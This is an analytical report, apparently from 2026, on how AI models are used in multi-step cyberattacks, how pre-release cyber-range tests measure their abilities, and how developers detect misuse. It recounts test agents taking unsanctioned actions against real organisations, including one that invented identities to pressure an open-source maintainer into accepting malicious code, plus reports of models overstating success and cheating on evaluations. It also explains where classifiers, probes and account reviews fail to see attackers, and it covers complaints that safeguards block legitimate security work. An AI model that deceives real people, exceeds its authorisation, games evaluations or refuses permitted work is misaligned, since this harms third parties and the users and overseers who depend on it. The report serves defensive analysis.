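A malware author can test a program on their own computer and try again as often as they like, but inside a victim's network, one failed attempt may raise an alarm. For example, trying the credentials that the model invented for GTG-1002 would produce failed logins.

If attackers were held back by unreliable models, their use of models in the later stages of an attack should grow as models improve. It did grow slightly during the study, but better detection or more experienced attackers could also explain the increase. A stronger test would compare people using older models with people using newer ones in the same month, which Guru and colleagues don't do.

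#### Developers ban accounts before the later stages

Anthropic wants its detection systems to catch people who have built working malware but are not known to have used it. The better it does this, the fewer late-stage cases it will record. Suppose 100 attackers use a model to prepare, and 60 of them would go on to use it inside a network. If the developer bans half of those 60 before they do, it will record 100 people preparing but only 30 using the model inside a network, even though the attackers' intentions haven't changed.

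Some accounts clearly lasted longer. Verizon mentions extreme cases with 40 or 50 techniques, in campaigns that ran over many sessions. Attacks also end early for reasons unrelated to bans, since someone who never gets into a network doesn't need help moving through it. Anthropic could test the effect of bans by checking whether accounts that stayed active longer reached later stages, but the study gives no figures on how long accounts lasted.

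#### Attackers use other models for other tasks

OpenAI also reported in October 2025 that it was increasingly finding attackers who appeared to use several AI models. One group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to write phishing emails and work on malware. It overlapped with the group Volexity had described the same month. The operators also asked ChatGPT about automating more of their work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. They seemed to want a system that would find email addresses on websites and tailor content to each target. OpenAI couldn't confirm whether they built it, or which model they used if they did.

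Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* goes further than OpenAI's own account of the Chinese-language group, saying that attackers typically planned with ChatGPT and then used other models to carry out their plans. Ben Nimmo, a principal investigator at OpenAI, told reporters that when attackers use several models, investigators get "just a glimpse" of how they use any one of them. In February 2026, OpenAI again wrote that attackers may use different models at different points in their work.

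Changing accounts can have the same effect as changing models. OpenAI banned a set of Korean-language accounts that each seemed to focus on a specific task. If Claude users do the same, a study that counts accounts will record several narrow users instead of one broad operation. Some attackers also switch accounts during a break-in. Anthropic found that ShinyHunters affiliates who stole a victim's keys for AI services moved their own attack work onto those keys. The activity then appeared to come from the victim, and the attackers' original account might seem to have stopped early. Guru and colleagues don't explain how they treated stolen keys.

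*Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, argues that the data probably understate what the most capable attackers are doing, because they may deliberately choose models that Anthropic can't monitor. This is plausible, and it would hide late-stage use in particular if these attackers are also the ones who use AI inside networks. But the state-sponsored group GTG-1002 used Claude, so capable attackers don't always avoid monitoring.

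#### Developers seldom see what happens at the victim

When an agent runs on a company's model, the company can see the agent's commands and their results, even if the agent is inside a victim's network. The company can't see programs that people run elsewhere, just as OpenAI couldn't see the Russian-speaking developer's malware running.

A developer can see only how people use its own models, but this affects the early concentration of recorded use less than it might seem. If someone has a model write malware and then does the break-in by hand, they have used AI only for preparation, so the record is correct. The record is misleading if they used another developer's model for the break-in. The developer may also misread a request for help with a script if it can't tell whether the script is running in a lab or on a victim's network.

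It matters much more for judging harm. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network in the data Verizon analysed, but it was the way in for 16% of the breaches in Verizon's own records, the same share as the year before. Heavy use of AI to prepare phishing didn't visibly make it a more common way into organisations, although the number of phishing breaches could have grown along with the total, and the two datasets cover slightly different periods.

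#### What the data can separate

The published figures aren't enough to tell how much each of these explanations contributes to the gap between 69% and 6.5%. Most attackers did have the means to let a model act, because 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, an agent that can run commands. Models were also capable of at least some late-stage work, since some accounts used them for every tactic in the framework.

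The explanation with the most direct support is that work before the launch resembles ordinary programming, which fits both the tasks attackers chose and the tool most of them used. The need for reliability is also a plausible explanation, but its effect is hard to separate from everything else that changed during the year. Bans, other models and stolen keys could all hide late-stage use. Nobody outside the companies can estimate how much is hidden without knowing how long each account lasted and which accounts belonged to the same operation.

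### The drift towards later stages

The share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months of the study to 56% in the second. Nearly all of this increase must have come from a shift from low to medium, because Verizon reports that less than 1% of its 793 accounts, or fewer than eight, were rated high or critical.

The mix of techniques also changed. Account discovery (finding out which user accounts exist on a victim's systems) rose by 8.9%, and automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Capability development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues don't specify whether these are percentage points or changes relative to the first half of the year. This matters because a relative rise of 8.9% would turn 100 cases into 109, which could easily be chance.

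Their full study calls this a "subtle directional shift" and says that the concentration in the early stages stayed stable all year. This cautious wording fits the numbers better than the stronger claim in Anthropic's shorter companion piece that attackers' use of AI shifted from getting into systems to working inside them.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk scores. If investigators learn more about each account, they may find clearer evidence of intent and harm, which would raise scores even if attackers behaved as before. A move from chat to Claude Code would also raise scores, because the scoring method assigns more points to coding agents than to chat. The study doesn't give the share of Claude Code users for each half of the year.

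Still, the researchers have reason to think attackers' behaviour changed too. They saw more requests for work inside networks, including from people with low or moderate skill who would previously have asked only for help with preparation. The techniques changed in the same direction, although by much less than the risk scores rose.

### Does "mainly before the attack" still hold?

Up to March 2026, most banned Claude accounts were probably doing work that comes before an attack is launched. Writing malware was ten times as common as lateral movement, and the lateral movement figure includes people who only wanted code. This is uncertain mainly because many of the techniques in between, such as taking data from a victim's computer, could be counted as use before or after the launch.

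The claim is much weaker as a description of where AI does harm. If 95 people wrote malware with a model but never managed to use it, while five others ran agents that each broke into 40 organisations, 95% of the use, counted by account, would come before any attack. But the other 5% would be responsible for all 200 break-ins, which would barely show up in a study that counts each technique once per account.

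The claim may also be out of date. The study ends in March 2026, and AI carried out or coordinated most of the attacks among Anthropic's selected cases that September. Anthropic could check whether the typical attacker has changed too by repeating the study and recording, for each technique, whether the model wrote the code or carried out the action, and whether the target was a lab or a real victim.

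## Why do the strongest abilities appear first in tests made before a model's release?

Testers usually get a new model before the public does, and they run it without the safeguards that later users face. Developers then restrict their most capable models or add safeguards when they release them. An ability can therefore show up in a test well before attackers can use it. For the strongest abilities, the claim that multi-step attacks appear mainly before a model's release holds up well, although some of the most revealing tests used models that developers had already released. Those tests differed from ordinary use in their lack of safeguards rather than their timing.

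### From puzzles to simulated networks

AISI has tracked models' cyber abilities since 2023. It first questioned models in a chat, then moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded 73% of the time.

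Each of these challenges tests only one skill. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) also criticised them as unrealistic, too simple for advanced systems and poor at representing real defenders' monitoring. AISI therefore started building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must complete a chain of stages to reach its objective.

One of these ranges, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for it. Testers record how many steps the agent completes and whether it reaches the end. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, according to the technology news site TechInformed, so an agent that completes 16 steps has probably done well under half of the work.

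Each attempt has a limit on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. On The Last Ones, the limit is usually 100 million. In early tests, raising it from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the person running the model.

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a similar test of 18 American and Chinese models. Booz Allen, a US defence contractor, scored the agents on seven stages of an intrusion, using the network's logs rather than the models' claims. This was a sensible precaution because the model in the GTG-1002 campaign often overstated its success. Seventeen of the 18 models got into the network, but only one completed the full chain. Booz Allen concludes that the United States must speed up its work on AI for both attack and defence. It sells such work to the government, so the scores deserve more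 weight than the conclusion. It has since tested newer models and revised its ranking.

### The results of 2026

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported better results for a newer version of the same model, which also finished "Cooling Tower", a shorter range that simulates an attack on an industrial control system. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported tests of two OpenAI models on AISI's hardest range so far.

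| Model | Range | Attempts that reached the end | Budget or cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None (average 16 of 32 steps) | Up to 100 million tokens |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 (average 22 of 32 steps) | Up to 100 million tokens |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens |
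| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs | Median $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | Median $168 |

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes Zero Energy, a range that simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Earlier ranges had a deliberately weak route for the models to find, but this one had none. AISI told the agents to gain control of the research systems and let them choose the method. The agents formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test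 them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that AISI had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

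Twelve successes out of twelve don't prove that the model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still win twelve times in a row about once in twenty tries:

0.78¹² ≈ 0.05

The figure for GPT-6 Astra also covers only the runs that finished. But the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, is far too large to be due to chance.

Developers and the evaluators they work with publish results too. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber ability. It got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark, and found exploitable zero-days in browser and operating system targets. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI security, reports more mixed results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The average success rate on multi-step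 scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On a separate set of tasks involving real software and hardware, it solved 39% of the hard challenges and none of the "Elite" ones.

The same model gets a perfect score on Zero Energy but not on Irregular's harder tests. A perfect score mostly means that the test has become too easy to show the model's limits, so the harder tests are now more informative.

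AISI measures the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long the tasks would take a human expert. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and they did so well on the longest tasks that AISI could no longer estimate their limits with any precision.

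### What testers have that attackers lack

Early access gives testers a lead, but it can be short. Constantin dates AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra to 10–13 November 2026, and OpenAI launched the model about a week later. The public learned of the result only on 1 December. If timing were the only difference between testers and attackers, attackers would have caught up within days.

The safeguards matter more. Developers usually release a model with classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous use, but AISI has them switched off for its tests because it wants to know the most that a model could do. Anthropic says it is standard to run this kind of test without a model's cyber safeguards. Ordinary users get a more restricted model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to trick it into giving disallowed cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6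 Sol. A chain of actions needs many requests, so one refusal can interrupt it. But a disguise that works for one request may keep working for later ones, as GTG-1002's did for a while.

Money explains less of the gap between testers and criminals than one might expect. Testers can afford to let an agent run for days, and more tokens still bring better results. The Decoder, an AI news site, puts AISI's cost for a 100-million-token range attempt at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. The extortionist of summer 2025 demanded at least $75,000 from each victim, so a few hundred dollars per attempt would hardly have deterred that person. These prices leave out the work of building a scaffold and choosing a target, but a determined criminal could pay for what AISI did on Zero Energy, though not for access to the model without its safeguards.

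### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

With Mythos Preview, Anthropic went beyond adding safeguards and withheld the model from general release. According to Airbus Protect (2026), a security consultancy, Anthropic gave it only to a limited group of partners working on defence, under an initiative called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from a research organisation that studies AI progress, puts the initiative at more than $100 million. Its stated aim was to "secure the world's most critical software". The reasoning is that defenders who have the model first can find and repair some flaws before attackers have anything comparable.

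People disagree about how much time this gave defenders. Sceptics cited by Epoch AI pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI's results partly support them. By May, AISI had reported that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones as often as the April version of Mythos Preview. If a competitor reaches the same ability within weeks, one company's restraint can't keep it scarce for long, and the defenders' advantage also depends on the competitor's safeguards.

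Anthropic released a successor, Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026. By November, the company was offering one underlying model in two forms, Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

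So far, no attacks are known to have occurred under this approach. In its September 2026 account of misuse, Anthropic reports that it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models. Across all seven kinds of harm it covered, the only case involving these models was illicit distillation, which means using a model's output to train another model without permission. The attackers in the cyber cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which are less capable.

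Anthropic credits safeguards that greatly reduce these models' ability to do harmful cyber work. That may well be right, but there are other possible reasons. The account ends in August 2026, when Mythos 5 had been out for less than three months. Investigators can report only the misuse they find. The attackers also may not have needed stronger models, since hacktivists, thieves and spies all broke into organisations with the ones they had.

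### What the tests leave out

The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and an agent loses nothing by setting off an alarm. Zero Energy is more realistic, with automated protection on its machines, but it has no security team to respond to intrusions. Zorz lists further limits: the machines lacked the security updates issued from September 2026 onwards, one built-in Windows protection was off for technical reasons, the goal was narrow, and a configuration mistake gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended.

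Some of the differences may make the range harder to break into than some real companies' networks. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that most organisations accumulate. Real users fall for deceptive emails, and forgotten systems often go unpatched.

The missing cost of being caught probably matters most. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of its attempts, as Mythos Preview did in April. If failures cost nothing, an attacker can simply try ten times, and the chance of at least one success is very high:

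1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

Now suppose that each failed attempt has a 50% chance of alerting defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. The attacker gets another try only after a failure that nobody notices, which happens in 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of attempts. Even with unlimited tries, the overall chance of success is then much lower:

0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.46

The 50% is invented, but the example shows why a result from a range without defenders doesn't directly measure the risk to a company that has them. It also shows why the rise from 3 in 10 to 12 in 12 is so important, since an attacker who nearly always succeeds on the first attempt rarely faces the consequences of failing.

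Tests can also understate ability. AISI uses a fairly simple scaffold in some of its tests and caps the tokens, and it expects results would keep improving beyond the cap. For Zero Energy, it noted that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could help. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a skilled human attacker, although people used models this way in most of the real operations described so far. AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which can overstate ability by giving a model credit for a skill it doesn't have.

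The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result without waiting for a more realistic test. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), it wrote that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". That is reasonable for a body whose job is to prepare others, since organisations need months or years to improve their security, but it is a judgement about what attackers could soon do. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) noted in late September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

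### Agents that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, several agents under test went beyond simulated networks and acted against real organisations. One case in July involved OpenAI models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to Booz Allen, the AI found new flaws by itself and broke into a live network, completing every stage of an attack.

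Anthropic then disclosed four incidents from its own testing. All four happened during cyber evaluations built by the same outside partner, and the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation. Anthropic later had Claude review 9.2 million records of model activity that a first scan had flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes events at the institute between 25 and 28 July. AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

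In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it had depended on people being careful.

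Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five, involved such an action. This isn't a reliable rate. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and the runs influenced each other because later agents found and used messages and accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. Some agents also had faulty instructions that led them to believe the task had no legitimate solution, though AISI says this doesn't explain everything.

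The same day, OpenAI disclosed two more incidents, one involving a break-in at a real website. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports at least four such disclosures in a month. The word "escaped" in that title doesn't fit AISI's case, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and none of them tried to break out of the test environment. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) makes the same distinction.

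None of these incidents was misuse, because nobody asked an agent to attack an outsider. AISI concluded that its agents acted this way to complete their assigned task, but hasn't established when, or how fully, the agent understood that the people it was deceiving were real.

That uncertainty matters much more for judging the model's intentions than for judging its abilities. A range can only imitate a real organisation, whereas these agents dealt with real organisations and with people who could refuse them. The agents also came up with steps that nobody had suggested, such as inventing identities, so an attacker with the same model and no safeguards might not need to think of those steps.

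However, the incidents don't show that the models can defeat good defences. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems in tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. An ordinary criminal could have done the same. The Hugging Face case, which involved newly discovered flaws, is better evidence of advanced ability. The open-source case mainly shows persistence, since one attentive maintainer stopped it.

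### Open-weight models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict who uses it, add safeguards later or withdraw it. None of this works for an open-weight model after release, because anyone can remove the safeguards and the developer can't recall the copies. Testing before release is therefore the developer's last chance to act on a bad result.

One assessment did appear before a model's weights were due to be published. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found Kimi K3 well behind the best closed models. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models and 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest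 open-weight model on cyber tasks.

Moonshot tried a different safeguard for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would not learn some of what an attacker needs. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%.

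The filter doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but this reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. Attacks rely heavily on programming and patient troubleshooting, which a model also learns from harmless material. Moonshot could hardly have removed that material without ruining the product.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) provides similar evidence. On three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, and neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5.

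It is also unclear how long such filtering lasts once people can retrain the model themselves. AISI studied the method for biology in open-weight models and found it effective, but not necessarily durable against further training. The same may not be true for cyber skills, but the finding is a reason to doubt that filtering would last there.

In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Its December results suggest that the gap has stayed broadly the same since July. If that continues, an open-weight model that can match GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would arrive in the first half of 2027.

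## How is multi-step misuse detected and stopped?

AI developers rely on several layers of safeguards because no single one covers a whole chain of steps. Some act on one request within moments, while others depend on people who may study an account for days. Anthropic's layers include policy, training, testing and real-time enforcement. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* lists classifiers, protections inside the model and disabling malicious accounts among the safeguards for Gemini.

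### What each layer can see

Suppose the criminals who want the insurance company's customer records give the whole job to an agent that runs on a commercial model. The first obstacle is the model's training to refuse clearly malicious requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives stealing credentials as an example. The model can use what is in its current session, including earlier steps and tool results, so it may stop halfway if it opens a file showing that the insurer never agreed to a test. But it usually has no information about other sessions, and it can't check who the user is.

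The next safeguard is a classifier, a separate program that judges a request or a reply, so it can step in even when the model would have complied. OpenAI distinguishes refusals by the model from system-level measures, which block a request, slow it down or send it elsewhere. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, cyber requests that its classifiers flagged went to an older model, Opus 4.8, visibly to the user, according to a company statement that Willison quotes. A classifier that judges single requests works best on steps that are harmful in almost any context, such as writing ransomware. It has much less evidence of misuse when the agent is about to scan the insurer's servers.

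A probe reads a model's internal activity, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Researchers train the probe on examples to recognise patterns that tend to accompany a certain kind of task. The probe can reveal something about the task that the wording of a request doesn't. It only covers what the model is processing at that moment, so it can't connect today's session with last week's. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic has expanded its probes to cover risky behaviour found in the study of 832 accounts, but they give no accuracy figures.

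Reviews of whole sessions and accounts are the first layer that covers the order of the steps. If one account maps the insurer's network, tests passwords on it and then sorts its customer records, the sequence looks a lot like a theft. Anthropic is developing signals for such patterns, including long runs of autonomous action and a model's own decisions about where to go next. A review can also link sessions weeks apart if the developer has kept the data.

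Human investigators can look beyond the developer's own logs. They can compare an account with public reports, recognise that several accounts belong to one group, or follow up a tip. Anthropic discovered one of the influence campaigns in its September 2026 report because outside researchers had contacted the company. Human investigators are slow, though, and some of the thefts in the same report took only hours.

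Banning an account stops a group from continuing the operation from that account, but it doesn't recover the data or remove a backdoor from the insurer's network. The group may also come back under another name, so after banning the accounts behind GTG-10007, Anthropic added monitoring to catch related activity.

Banning an account does not close the access an attacker has already gained to other systems, but a warning can help victims close it. A developer's logs may show which systems an agent entered before the victim notices the intrusion. In the ShinyHunters cases, Anthropic contacted victims, authorities and industry partners. In September it also published indicators of compromise for several groups, which any organisation can look for on its own network. Critics had complained that its report on GTG-1002 contained no such indicators.

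### Why most alarms can be false

Attackers are probably rare among people who use a model for security work, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms, as in the survey of exposed systems. The numbers in this example are also invented.

Suppose a developer handles a million security-related sessions, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That gives 950 true alarms and 9,990 false ones:

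950 ÷ (950 + 9,990) ≈ 0.09

Only about 9% of flagged sessions come from attackers, so if the developer blocked every flagged session, it would interrupt more than ten legitimate users for each attacker.

Now suppose that a second, independent check keeps 90% of the true alarms and only 2% of the false ones. That leaves 855 true alarms and about 200 false ones:

855 ÷ (855 + 200) ≈ 0.81

After the second check, about 81% of the remaining alarms are correct, and investigators have roughly 1,050 cases to read instead of nearly 11,000. But the second check also wrongly discards 95 malicious sessions that the detector had flagged. With the 50 that the detector missed, 145 of the 1,000 malicious sessions go undetected.

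The improvement depends on the second check being independent, meaning that it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Two classifiers that read the same request may both misjudge it because of the same security jargon. If the second check kept half of the false alarms instead of 2%, only about 15% of the remaining alarms would be correct.

Evidence from a whole session can serve as the second check because it contains information that the flagged request lacks. For example, two people might each ask a model to find flaws in the code of a login page. One then has the model repair the code and rerun the tests. The other has it try the flaw on a dozen companies' websites and download their customer tables. The first detector receives the same request in both cases, so only the later steps distinguish them.

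However, one suspicious sign in a session is rarely enough to confirm misuse. Guru and colleagues found that a few techniques, such as extracting stored passwords from an operating system, were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as among all the accounts they studied. If a sign were five times as common in malicious sessions as in wrongly flagged ones, finding it would raise the chance that an alarm is right from 9% to about 32%, so about two in three alarms with that sign would still be false.

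### Verified access for defenders

A hired penetration tester's session can look the same as an attacker's from start to finish. When it does, telling them apart requires evidence from outside the session, such as who the tester is and who authorized the test. Anthropic and OpenAI both verify defenders and relax some safeguards for those they approve.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had one level of access until October 2026 and now has three. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers for approved users.

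| Tier | Work it is meant for | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, developing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users |
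| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Defensive work, such as reviewing code and analysing malware | Organisations and individuals |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Authorised penetration tests, developing exploits | Organisations |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's access policies differed more in April 2026 than they do now. That month, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* contrasted OpenAI's plan to verify many defenders with Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations. All of Anthropic's tiers now include Mythos models, so even an independent researcher can apply to use one. OpenAI is stricter with its strongest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Daybreak Blue users get the same safeguards on it as everyone else, and only Daybreak Red reduces the refusals.

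Applicants have to prove who they are. Anthropic asks individuals for a government identity document and sometimes a live photograph, and OpenAI requires them to have a physical security key. A company's in-house testing team that wants Red Team Access must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This helps establish that the tests are authorized, which can't be determined with a classifier, although Anthropic still has to trust the team's statement for each test.

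Anthropic prohibits approved participants in all three tiers from carrying out extortion, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data. It also requires participants, except some organisations, to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse within the programme. According to an earlier October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic might turn down an applicant for reasons such as mainly serving military, intelligence or police customers, which makes it more likely that someone will pass on or repurpose the capabilities.

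Verification can also fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, withdrew Daybreak Blue from the affected individual accounts, and asked their owners to reapply. It hasn't said whether anyone unsuitable gained access.

### The complaint that safeguards block defenders

Many security professionals did not need special access until developers tightened their classifiers. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes triggering Anthropic's new safeguards that April after asking Claude Code for help with the settings of a common programming tool. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes a surge in false alarms that users reported after Opus 4.7's release.

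The complaints grew louder in June, when Anthropic released Fable 5. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM's X-Force security team, said it "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post. The Context's *Fable's Guardrails Are Blocking the Security Researchers Who Want to Use It* (2026) treats the dispute as a disagreement over who gets to define legitimate use. But *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* quotes someone from an AI security start-up who thought it was better to start with strict limits and loosen them over time.

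Complaints can't show how common false alarms are, because people whose requests go through have little reason to post about it. But we would expect such complaints if attackers are as rare as in the invented example.

A disagreement that same month shows why more accurate classifiers wouldn't settle every case. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to write proofs of concept, which are programs that demonstrate a flaw. People familiar with Amazon's concerns called this a jailbreak, meaning a way past the safeguards. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had seen a copy of the findings, said the prompts were designed to support defensive work and didn't involve mass exploitation. Security teams use proofs of concept to understand a flaw and check that a repair works, but attackers can use them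 as a starting point for an exploit, so reasonable people can disagree about whether the model should have written them.

The developers accept part of the criticism. OpenAI acknowledged in February that restrictions had "historically created friction for good-faith work" and presented verified access as the remedy. Anthropic warns that even approved users may find permitted work blocked while it refines its classifiers. It also argues that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so it tries to make them narrow or very difficult to find.

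Anthropic also apologised in June for making "the wrong tradeoff" with a separate set of Fable 5 safeguards, which restricted the development of AI models and had been invisible to users (Fortune, 2026). Its explanation is relevant to cyber safeguards too. Anthropic said that people can test a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, whereas an invisible one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. However, legitimate users affected by an invisible safeguard can't tell why their work is going badly.

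### What the MITRE framework doesn't name

Companies that share warnings need common terms for what they have seen, and most use the MITRE framework. It had an entry for each step of GTG-1002's campaign but none for the autonomous linking of those steps that made the campaign unusual.

Technique labels alone don't capture the speed or scale of an attack. If one intruder spent three weeks working through a network by hand, and another had an agent do the same things to 20 companies in an afternoon, both attacks would get the same list of techniques, although the second would leave defenders far less time to react. Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories that span the existing tactics and describe how an attacker links techniques together. In June 2026, they wrote that Anthropic was discussing this with MITRE.

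*Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* (Rees) marks the entries that MITRE added in October 2026. In the columns from reconnaissance to defense impairment, the new entries about AI cover prompt injection, an attack on an AI system that feeds it instructions to make it act against its owner's wishes. None of the new entries in those columns names autonomous chaining. MITRE (2026) also maintains ATLAS, a separate catalogue of threats to AI systems. MITRE has therefore responded to the spread of AI, but apparently not yet in the way Anthropic asked.

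Victims would also find it difficult to use a label for chaining, because a model's commands can look just like a person's. Victims may have to infer chaining from the pace of an intrusion, or from signs that the same intruder was active in many places at once.

### Where developers lose sight of attackers

Most of these layers work only if the developer runs the model. With an open-weight model, only the training remains, and people can alter that. In February, OpenAI said it expected many models with strong cyber abilities, including open-weight ones, to be widely available soon, and gave this as a reason to get its own tools to defenders first.

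Attackers who use several providers cause a milder version of the same problem, because no single developer can see the whole chain of steps. Sharing information helps, but a developer must first recognise its own part of the chain as suspicious.

Stolen access interferes with account review in particular. Customers connect their software to a model with an API key, a secret code that identifies the account and lets the provider bill it for use. According to Anthropic, a stolen key gives a thief something to sell, computing power that somebody else pays for, and cover, since the activity appears to come from the key's owner. ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks to run attacks on other organisations, including one that compromised a French retail chain. The hacktivist GTG-50029 ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

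A stolen key gives an attacker imperfect cover. If the key has only been used to answer shoppers' questions, its sudden use to explore corporate networks will stand out. But the developer then has to work out whether the customer has changed how it uses the model, hired a security tester or had its key stolen. Disabling the key will stop a thief but may also shut down the customer's chatbot.

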